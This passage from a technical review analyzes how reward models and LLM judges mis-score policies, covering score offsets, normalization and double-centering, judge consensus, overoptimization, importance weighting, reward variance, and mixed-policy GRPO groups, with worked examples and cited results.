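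| B's mean quality | 7 | 5 |
| B's offset | 0 | 2 |
| Mean scores of A and B | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| Correct ranking | B is better | A and B are equal |

Suppose the responses within each policy vary in the same way in both worlds, so that the individual scores match as well as the averages. A method that takes only these scores as input must then give the same answer in both worlds. Ranking B first is wrong in World 2, declaring a tie is wrong in World 1, and ranking A first is wrong in both.

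The same scores can also fit opposite rankings. In a third world, B's mean quality is 4 and its offset is 3, so A is better, but the scores are the same as in the other two worlds. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a method that ranks B first with probability p does so in all three worlds. Collecting more responses doesn't help either, because it only measures the same 2-point gap more precisely.

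Every correction without labels therefore assumes that one of the two worlds is the real one. Comparing raw averages assumes World 1, while ranking within each policy assumes World 2, because it produces a tie between the policies whatever their scores are. Either assumption may be right, but the scores alone can't provide the evidence for it.

Biologists face the same problem. Hicks and Irizarry designed a statistical test for detecting when quantile normalization might be unsafe. It checks whether the distributions differ more between groups of samples than within them. It found large differences between brain and liver tissue, and between normal and cancerous lung tissue. But Hicks and Irizarry stress that data alone can't show whether such a difference is biological or comes from how laboratories handled the samples. Similarly, a test on two policies would show that their scores differ,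 which the evaluator already knows, but it wouldn't explain the difference.

Where global differences are likely, Hicks and Irizarry suggest adding a known quantity of control material to every sample. Any difference in the control readings must then come from the processing. Adding the same control responses to each policy's set wouldn't reveal a policy offset, because a reward model given only the text would score them the same every time. The offset comes from the way the policy writes, so the evaluator needs quality labels for some of the policy's own responses.

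### When normalization is justified

Ranking within each policy is safe if the evaluator knows that the policies are equally good. This is rare on a leaderboard, but it can be true of batches from one policy. Suppose a developer randomly splits a policy's responses into two halves and scores one in March and the other in June, after an update to the reward model. The halves have about the same quality, so any large difference between their score distributions must come from the update.

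Zhao, Wong and Goh (2020), in *How to do quantile normalization correctly for gene expression data analyses*, similarly recommend splitting samples by class, such as healthy and diseased tissue, and normalizing each class separately. This worked well, while normalizing the whole data set at once produced more false positives and more missed differences. For policies, this would mean matching the March and June batches of A to each other and doing the same for B, without matching A to B. The differences between A and B would remain, including any policy offset.

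The assumption can also hold approximately when two policies differ on only a few prompts. Hicks and Irizarry simulated data from 450,000 DNA sites and tried to find the sites that differed between two groups. When 1% of the sites differed, quantile normalization produced 873 false discoveries, the same number as a procedure that first tested whether normalization was appropriate. When 10% differed, quantile normalization produced 6,583 and the other procedure 4,887. A developer who has changed how a policy handles dates, for example, might use quantile normalization to find the affected prompts, but it would be a poor choice for measuring a change that improved most responses.

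Normalization is also harmless when only the order of responses within a policy matters. In best-of-N sampling, the highest-scoring response stays the highest. A developer who wants the best 40% of each policy's responses, perhaps to keep a variety of writing styles in a data set, can rank each policy's responses separately, though this lowers the average quality if some policies are better than others.

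A recent training method is of this kind. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, rank a policy's responses within a training group and convert each rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution:

score = Φ⁻¹((rank − 0.5) / N),

where N is the number of responses and Φ⁻¹ turns a position between 0 and 1 into a number of standard deviations from the mean. In a group of eight, the best response gets at most 1.53, however large its reward. The usual approach of subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation can give up to 2.65. The aim is to stop tasks with unusual reward scales from dominating training, so the method equalizes tasks rather than competing policies.

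### Poolwise: subtracting a reference mean

A milder correction subtracts an average instead of replacing scores with ranks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer experiment, described earlier, is the best test of it. They computed the reference mean for each prompt from six responses by Qwen3-1.7B and six by Llama-3.2-3B.

All six reward models selected worse responses after the subtraction. Mean helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for the Skywork model. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses, with drops of 0.10 and 0.22 points. Helpfulness fell at every selection rate from 10 to 70%.

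The cause was a shift toward prompts with worse responses. Of the 454 selected responses, 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts where human ratings were highest. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used some of the human ratings to choose how much of the reference mean to subtract, the best amount was zero for nearly every model. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, the correction also reduced the share of selected responses that followed all the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points.

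The loss varied with the reference policy. It was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger with only the six Qwen responses than with all twelve. Six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, led to a smaller loss than six from either Qwen or Llama. A reference mean therefore depends on the prompt, how well the reference policy handles it, and how the reward model scores that policy's style.

This experiment tests differences between prompts, not between policies. When every policy answers the same prompts, subtracting a reference mean from each prompt's scores doesn't change the gaps between the policies' average scores, so it can't remove a policy offset or a real difference in quality. In a small separate check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five policies different sets of prompts. Subtracting the reference means had no clear effect on how well the resulting rankings agreed with an LLM judge.

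With policies too, a correction can preserve every comparison between responses from the same policy and still make selection across policies worse, because the policies' average scores may contain information about quality. The size of the loss depends on how much of the difference between averages reflects quality, so a loss measured on other kinds of groups can't be assumed to hold for policies.

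Their data seem to include a real example of two data sets with similar variation in scores but different variation in quality. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts made up 45 to 65% of the variation in the scores of every model they tested, and 26% of the variation in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, they made up 34 to 64% of the variation in the six main reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Because response quality hardly differs between prompts on HelpSteer2, the same subtraction might remove little information about quality from its scores. The two data sets also used different raters and rating procedures, which may account for some of the contrast.

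### Double-centering a panel of judges

Several judges provide more information than one, because an evaluator can see where they disagree. Double-centering uses this to remove each judge's individual leanings. For judge j and policy k, it estimates the leaning as

leaning = (j's average for k) − (j's average for all policies) − (all judges' average for k) + (overall average).

Suppose judge 1 gives policy A an average of 9 and policy B an average of 5, while judge 2 gives A 5 and B 7. The judges average 7 and 6, the policies average 7 and 6, and the overall average is 6.5. Judge 1's leaning toward A is 9 − 7 − 7 + 6.5 = 1.5.

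| | A | B | Leaning toward A | A corrected | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 5 | +1.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 7 | −1.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

After the correction, both judges put A one point ahead, which matches the gap between the panel's original averages. Double-centering always gives every judge the panel's ranking and leaves the panel's averages unchanged. If both judges had given A 3 unearned points, the estimated leanings would be the same, and A would still wrongly lead.

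*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) applies the method to a different problem. Six judges scored the same software on 55 programming tasks in eight languages. Which judges gave higher scores depended on the language. GPT-4o, for example, scored the software 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges switched order in this way.

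Mahmood and colleagues estimated several corrections on some tasks, then tested them on other tasks by measuring how well the rankings in different languages agreed.

| Correction | Average Kendall correlation between languages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.650 |
| Subtracting each language's average | 0.650 |
| Standardizing the scores | 0.220 |
| Quantile normalization | −0.097 |
| Double-centering | 0.902 |

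Quantile normalization left no agreement. Mahmood and colleagues explain that aligning the score distributions destroys the ranking signal. If the judges' distributions become nearly the same, their averages hardly differ, and the remaining order is mostly noise.

Double-centering gives all languages the same ranking by construction, so its high value is less impressive than it looks. On the tasks used to estimate the correction, the correlation is exactly 1. The 0.902 is evidence that the leanings are stable enough to carry over to new tasks, but not that the shared ranking is correct. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that double-centering can't detect a shift that all the judges share in one language, and that it can remove real differences, such as a judge's greater competence in Arabic.

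Their evidence from human preferences is harder to interpret. On a second data set, five judges rated preferred and rejected responses in seven languages. The panel's average agreed with the human preference in 68.7% of 700 comparisons before the correction and 76.6% after it. But the formula makes the judges' leanings in each language add up to zero, so subtracting them should not change the panel's average or which response it prefers. The gain must therefore come from another part of the procedure, possibly the handling of ties, which counted as disagreements with the human preference.

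The study ranks judges, not policies. If the method were applied to policies, the leanings would correspond to the differences between judges that Awuni and colleagues used to measure favoritism toward a judge's own model family. Double-centering would stop a single Qwen judge from giving Qwen's responses more credit than the other judges do, but it would not remove a preference for Markdown that all the judges shared equally.

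### UDA: moving judges toward a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use the panel's average as a training target. Ten models answered 500 difficult prompts and also judged one another's answers, for a total of 450,000 comparisons. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, which change after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

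Here K determines how far one comparison can move a rating. In the ordinary system, K is the same for every comparison, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the prompt, which helps it detect self-preference. The network is trained without human labels to bring each judge's ratings close to the average ratings of all ten judges.

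Zhang and colleagues tested the network on 100 new prompts with human preferences. The typical spread between the judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 to 71 points. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

A second version of the network, without the inputs about the judge's own answer, made the judges agree even more, with a spread of 66 points, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, which is worse than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". An evaluator without human labels would have seen only the smaller spread and preferred the worse version.

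The plain average of the judges' original ratings, which served as the training target, correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings. This is higher than the corrected judges' average correlation, so an evaluator who already has all ten judges' verdicts could just average them. UDA may still help someone who can use only one judge later on.

Averaging worked well here because some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them, so their biases partly canceled. Zhang and colleagues argue that, at least in a simplified model, moving every judge toward the average can't increase the total size of their biases. But it reduces the total only if some judges are too high and others too low. Suppose four judges overrate a policy by 2 points and a fifth rates it correctly, so the average error is 1.6. Moving everyone halfway to the average lowers the four errors to 1.8 and raises the fifth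 from 0 to 0.8. The judges now disagree half as much, but their errors still add up to 8.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. This is a realistic concern because LLM judges often disagree with voters in the same cases. The same could happen with the five reward models that scored Gemma-SimPO, since four of them greatly overrated it. Adjusting the scores toward their consensus would move BTRM, the model closest to the human result, from an implied win rate of 51% toward the average of 70%.

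## Training on scores when policies change or are mixed

Training changes the policy with every update, and the same reward model usually scores every version. A constant offset would do no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which responses the optimizer favors. Offsets become a problem if they grow as the policy changes, or if a single update compares responses from several policies.

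### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* means that the reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses levels off or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a smaller reward model to imitate the gold model and used the smaller model's scores as the training reward. Many later studies copy this design, so "quality" in them means the score of another reward model.

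Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace overoptimization to the reward model's training responses, which in the usual pipeline all come from the starting policy. Suppose each extra 100 words adds a point of quality up to 300 words and subtracts a point after that. The starting policy writes 100 to 300 words, so annotators see only lengths at which longer is better. A reward model that can fit only a straight line adds one point per 100 words, which is exactly right for this policy. Training then makes the responses longer. At 500 words, the reward is two points higher than at 300, but the quality is two points lower, so the policy has acquired an offset of four points.

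The general argument assumes that no reward model can represent human preferences perfectly. Fitting then keeps errors small on the starting policy's responses, and the reward model that does this best is usually not the best one for a later policy's responses. More comparisons of the starting policy's responses don't help, because they only estimate the same reward model more precisely. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Penalizing drift from the starting policy limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

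### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer could fix this by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues avoid that expense by reusing the old comparisons with new weights, a technique called *importance weighting*. The weight of a pair is

weight = (p_now(chosen) / p_start(chosen)) × (p_now(rejected) / p_start(rejected)),

where p_start and p_now are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current policy would write the response. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on new pairs from the current policy. If the starting policy in the length example had occasionally written 500 words, the few pairs with such responses would come to dominate the fit, and the reward model would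 learn that they are too long. But the old data in the example contains no responses that long, so reweighting couldn't reveal the error.

The weights can become extreme because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 300 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the response is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. A few pairs could then determine the whole fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, and each time they reset the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

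The table compares standard training with three stages of the corrected method. It shows how often the gold reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Starting model and task | Standard training | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
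| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the reward model that most overrated Gemma-SimPO, so some of these gains could reflect Skywork's preferences. But the method still raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced Skywork as the source of labels and the final judge.

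Most of the improvement seems to come from the new drift penalty rather than the reweighted reward model. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%. Resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting the reward model therefore accounts for about 4 of the 12 points gained. Results in the main experiment varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs, so this is only modest evidence that reweighting helps. A small effect would make sense, since the flattened weights leave most pairs counting about equally.

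### Reward variance

A reward model can also suit one starting policy better than another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends partly on *reward variance*, or how much the rewards differ among the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt. Suppose one reward model gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and another gives them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. Both rank the responses identically, so best-of-N sampling picks the same one. In training, the push to make each response more or less likely is proportional to how far its reward is from the average, so the second reward model's pushes are 100 times weaker.

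Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times as long. This holds however accurate the reward model is, so even a perfectly accurate one can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still improve the policy quickly if it gives one excellent response a much higher reward than all others.

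Reward variance depends on the policy because responses that the policy rarely writes barely affect it. Suppose Y and Z are both excellent responses, and one reward model gives Y a high reward and everything else the same low reward, while a second does the same for Z. A policy that sometimes writes Y but almost never writes Z learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes Z but almost never writes Y. No single ranking of the reward models is therefore right for both policies, even if they start with the same average quality. The proof uses simplified policies in which every response has its own adjustable probability. A policy offset doesn't affect this result, because adding a constant to all of a policy's rewards doesn't change their variance.

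To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with seven different rewards, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. Five of the rewards came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own response pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The other two were ArmoRM itself and a version of ArmoRM with the same ranking but smaller differences between scores.

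| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
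| ArmoRM with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM itself, the increase in gold reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation comes partly from the experiment's design, because the only perfectly accurate reward among the six had the lowest variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the increase, at 0.94, though six rewards is a small sample for such comparisons.

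Training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on ArmoRM in the first couple of passes, but with longer training the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance therefore speeds up early progress, while inaccuracy limits how far the policy can improve. A second experiment, with several policies and four public reward models, showed the same tradeoff. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the gold reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

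### Errors that help training

Some errors in the reward can even speed up training. In Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the helpful errors are low rewards for mediocre responses. In a simplified setting, they show that a response's tendency to be written changes at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

A common response can gain probability faster than a better but rarer one, because the rate of gain is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre response with a reward of 0.8 in 20%, and bad responses with a reward of −1 otherwise. The average reward is −0.62, so the rate is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The policy soon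 writes the mediocre response almost every time. Learning then slows, because the excellent response is very rare and its reward is only 0.2 higher.

If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average is −0.98. The rate for the excellent response is now 0.02, and the rate for the mediocre one is slightly negative, so the policy moves directly toward the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that training can take arbitrarily longer with the correct reward than with the mistaken one if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

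A wrong reward usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average, or if the policy almost never writes the response. The same error can therefore be harmless for one policy and serious for another that often writes such responses. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors in which the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4.

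Earlier results were more favorable to ordinary accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Measuring accuracy on responses from the model they were optimizing didn't consistently help: the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling and rose to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. This seems to be only weak evidence against testing reward models on the policy's own responses, because the ten reward models in the study mainly differed in how noisy they were. Wen and colleagues created them by flipping different shares of the training labels, and all ten started from the same model as the policy, so the study was unlikely to find one that suited a particular policy.

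### Shared lineage

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built reward models from different starting models. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the original policy, on a similar set of tasks. The table shows four of the reward models.

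| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Policy after training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |

The Llama-based reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 but barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.1 points. Two other Llama-based reward models also did poorly, leaving the policy at 55.8 and 56.4. The base model doesn't explain all of the difference, because a Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork's preference data did worse than those whose training included the Tulu data, which had prompts matching the ones used to train the policy.

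The Llama-based reward model was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses from the policy that training started from. It could therefore rank that policy's responses well, so the problem must arise in training. Its rewards for typical Tulu responses may have been too close together, or the policy may have moved toward responses that the reward model misjudged. Malik and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

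Reward models do slightly favor text from the models they were built from. On 977 prompts, reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. Because this compares scorers with each other, as Awuni and colleagues did for LLM judges, differences in response quality cancel out. A preference for Tulu's style should make little difference to a Tulu policy in training, because it raises all the policy's rewards by about the same amount. But a Llama-based reward model might reward the policy for writing more like Llama, which could contribute to its poor results.

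The evidence on lineage comes from one policy and three reward models built from the same Llama model, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than use that reward model itself.

### Groups that mix policies

Many developers train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an *advantage*:

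advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one policy wrote the whole group, a policy offset raises every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantages. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change the advantages either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report an example from their training code. They added a bonus meant to give a judge extra reward for being right in both orders of a pair, but it doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group. Rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the bonus had no effect.

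An offset doesn't cancel if a group contains responses from more than one policy. This can happen when a developer adds a stronger model's responses to the group, or samples one model with several different system prompts. For example, if policy A's responses have quality 5 and 7, and policy B's have quality 4 and 6 with an offset of 3, then A's responses score 5 and 7 and B's score 7 and 9. The group's scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

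| Response | Quality | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from true quality | Advantage if each policy is normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5 | 5 | −1.41 | −0.45 | −1 |
| A, second | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.34 | 1 |
| B, first | 4 | 7 | 0 | −1.34 | −1 |
| B, second | 6 | 9 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 1 |

The best response, A's second, and the worst, B's first, both have an advantage of zero. Training encourages only B's second response and discourages only A's first, even though A's first is better than B's first. Normalizing each policy separately removes the offset, but also A's real lead of one point. As the earlier example of two worlds with identical scores showed, the developer can't determine from the scores how much of the gap to remove.

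### Style that varies within one policy

Even if one policy wrote the whole group, its style can vary from response to response. Suppose a policy writes four equally good responses, two of them with Markdown, and the reward model adds one point for Markdown. Scores of 6, 6, 7 and 7 give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, so training makes Markdown more common. A bonus of 0.01 would give nearly the same advantages, because the calculation divides by the group's standard deviation. Quality usually varies too, which reduces the effect of a small bonus, but the division can still magnify it when the responses are almost equally good.

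If the share of responses with Markdown rises from 30% to 90%, a one-point bonus for Markdown raises the average score by 0.6 without improving quality. Once every response uses Markdown, the bonus cancels within each group and training no longer rewards it. The policy's scores still include the full one-point offset in comparisons with other policies on the same reward model. Training can therefore produce a policy offset even though group normalization removes the offset at every step.

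The same normalization affects reward variance. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between rewards, which can strengthen a weak signal, but it also enlarges the errors in those differences. The theorem about reward variance doesn't directly cover training with this normalization.

### Pooled preference data

Preference data can also mix policies. Suppose a scorer labels pairs made of one response from A and one from B in the example above. A should win three of the four pairs, but the offset makes B win three and tie the fourth. Direct preference optimization on these labels would teach a policy to write like B. Pairs in which both responses come from the same policy keep their correct labels, so a developer who suspects an offset can reduce mislabeling by pairing responses within policies, but this discards any evidence about which policy is better.

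Pooled data can still be useful. The Tulu preference data that Malik and colleagues used contains about 270,000 pairs of responses from many models, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Training the Tulu policy directly on such pairs raised its average on the nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3, despite any biases GPT-4o has. The result doesn't show how much better the policy would have been without those biases. When Zhu and colleagues corrected Skywork before using it to label pairs from two policies, the resulting policy was only slightly better than without the correction.

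The mix of training data also affects what a reward model learns. Reward models trained on Tulu data favored Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork data did. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs chose correctly in 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but in only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it would later train. Replacing three-quarters of its data with the policy's own pairs raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 65.6% and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback to 73.2%. Using only the policy's pairs added another 0.4 points on those pairs but lost 10 points on UltraFeedback. For a developer who wants a reward model to handle several policies, this favors a mixture that includes responses from the policy being trained.

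Importance weighting is difficult to apply to such mixtures because it requires the probability that each response's source would produce it. A developer can calculate this probability for a single known starting policy, but often can't for models available only through a company's interface.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

The offset doesn't always grow during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. The reward was the estimated probability that an answer is correct, output by a layer added to a much larger language model. They calibrated the reward on 1,024 labeled responses from four other models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) and then left it unchanged during training.

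The new reward had an *expected calibration error* of 0.074 on 25,600 responses that the changing policy wrote during training. This error is the average gap between the estimated probability that a response is correct and the share of responses that were correct, after sorting responses into ten bins by estimate. A baseline judge with the same language model and calibration data, but without the added layer, had an error of 0.141. The new reward's average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, with no sign of overoptimization.

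| Training reward | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Baseline judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward worked about as well as the answer key, although it did not use the reference answers. The difference between the calibrated reward and the baseline judge is small enough that it could be due to chance. The baseline judge scored the policy 0.09 to 0.13 too low throughout training, but subtracting the group mean removes an offset that is the same for all the policy's responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that in 57% of groups the eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge's scores in those groups.

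The calibration didn't hold when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on only the problems that the policy usually failed. The average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. The policy did much better than that on ordinary problems, where the curve slightly underrated it, and worse on hard ones, where the curve overrated it. Random error produces this pattern when a single curve is used for policies of different quality. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.

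Mathematics is a favorable case because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on its style, and a program can check whether the reward has drifted. When human preferences are the criterion, differences in style are partly differences in quality, and nobody can check every response. The experiment is also a single run with one small policy and a judge about 15 times its size, so it doesn't show that a calibrated reward would stay accurate for a policy as capable as the judge.

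### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not be the best source of training rewards. They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, had learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others gave one immediately.

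At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, training with the immediate-answer judge produced the better policy, according to the gold judge. At each policy's best point in training, the average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their best point, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

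The same thing happened with successive versions of a single reasoning judge. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of the test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Both versions reasoned, so the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges doesn't easily explain this result. Reasoning had lowered some judges' preference for Markdown in Soumik's tests, but a judge that is less biased on fixed responses doesn't necessarily train a better policy.

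The reasoning judges also learned by a different method, GRPO, while the others learned directly from correct verdicts, so the result isn't evidence against reasoning itself. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the small judges and answers immediately. It may share preferences with the small judges that also answer immediately, and so overrate the policies they train. At its best point, one of those policies began 94% of its stories with the same line, and the gold judge still rated it highly.

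To check the ranking, Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge 42 times (52.5%), which is consistent with no difference. The much larger lead under the gold judge, which was meant to measure quality, may therefore be partly a policy offset in that judge.
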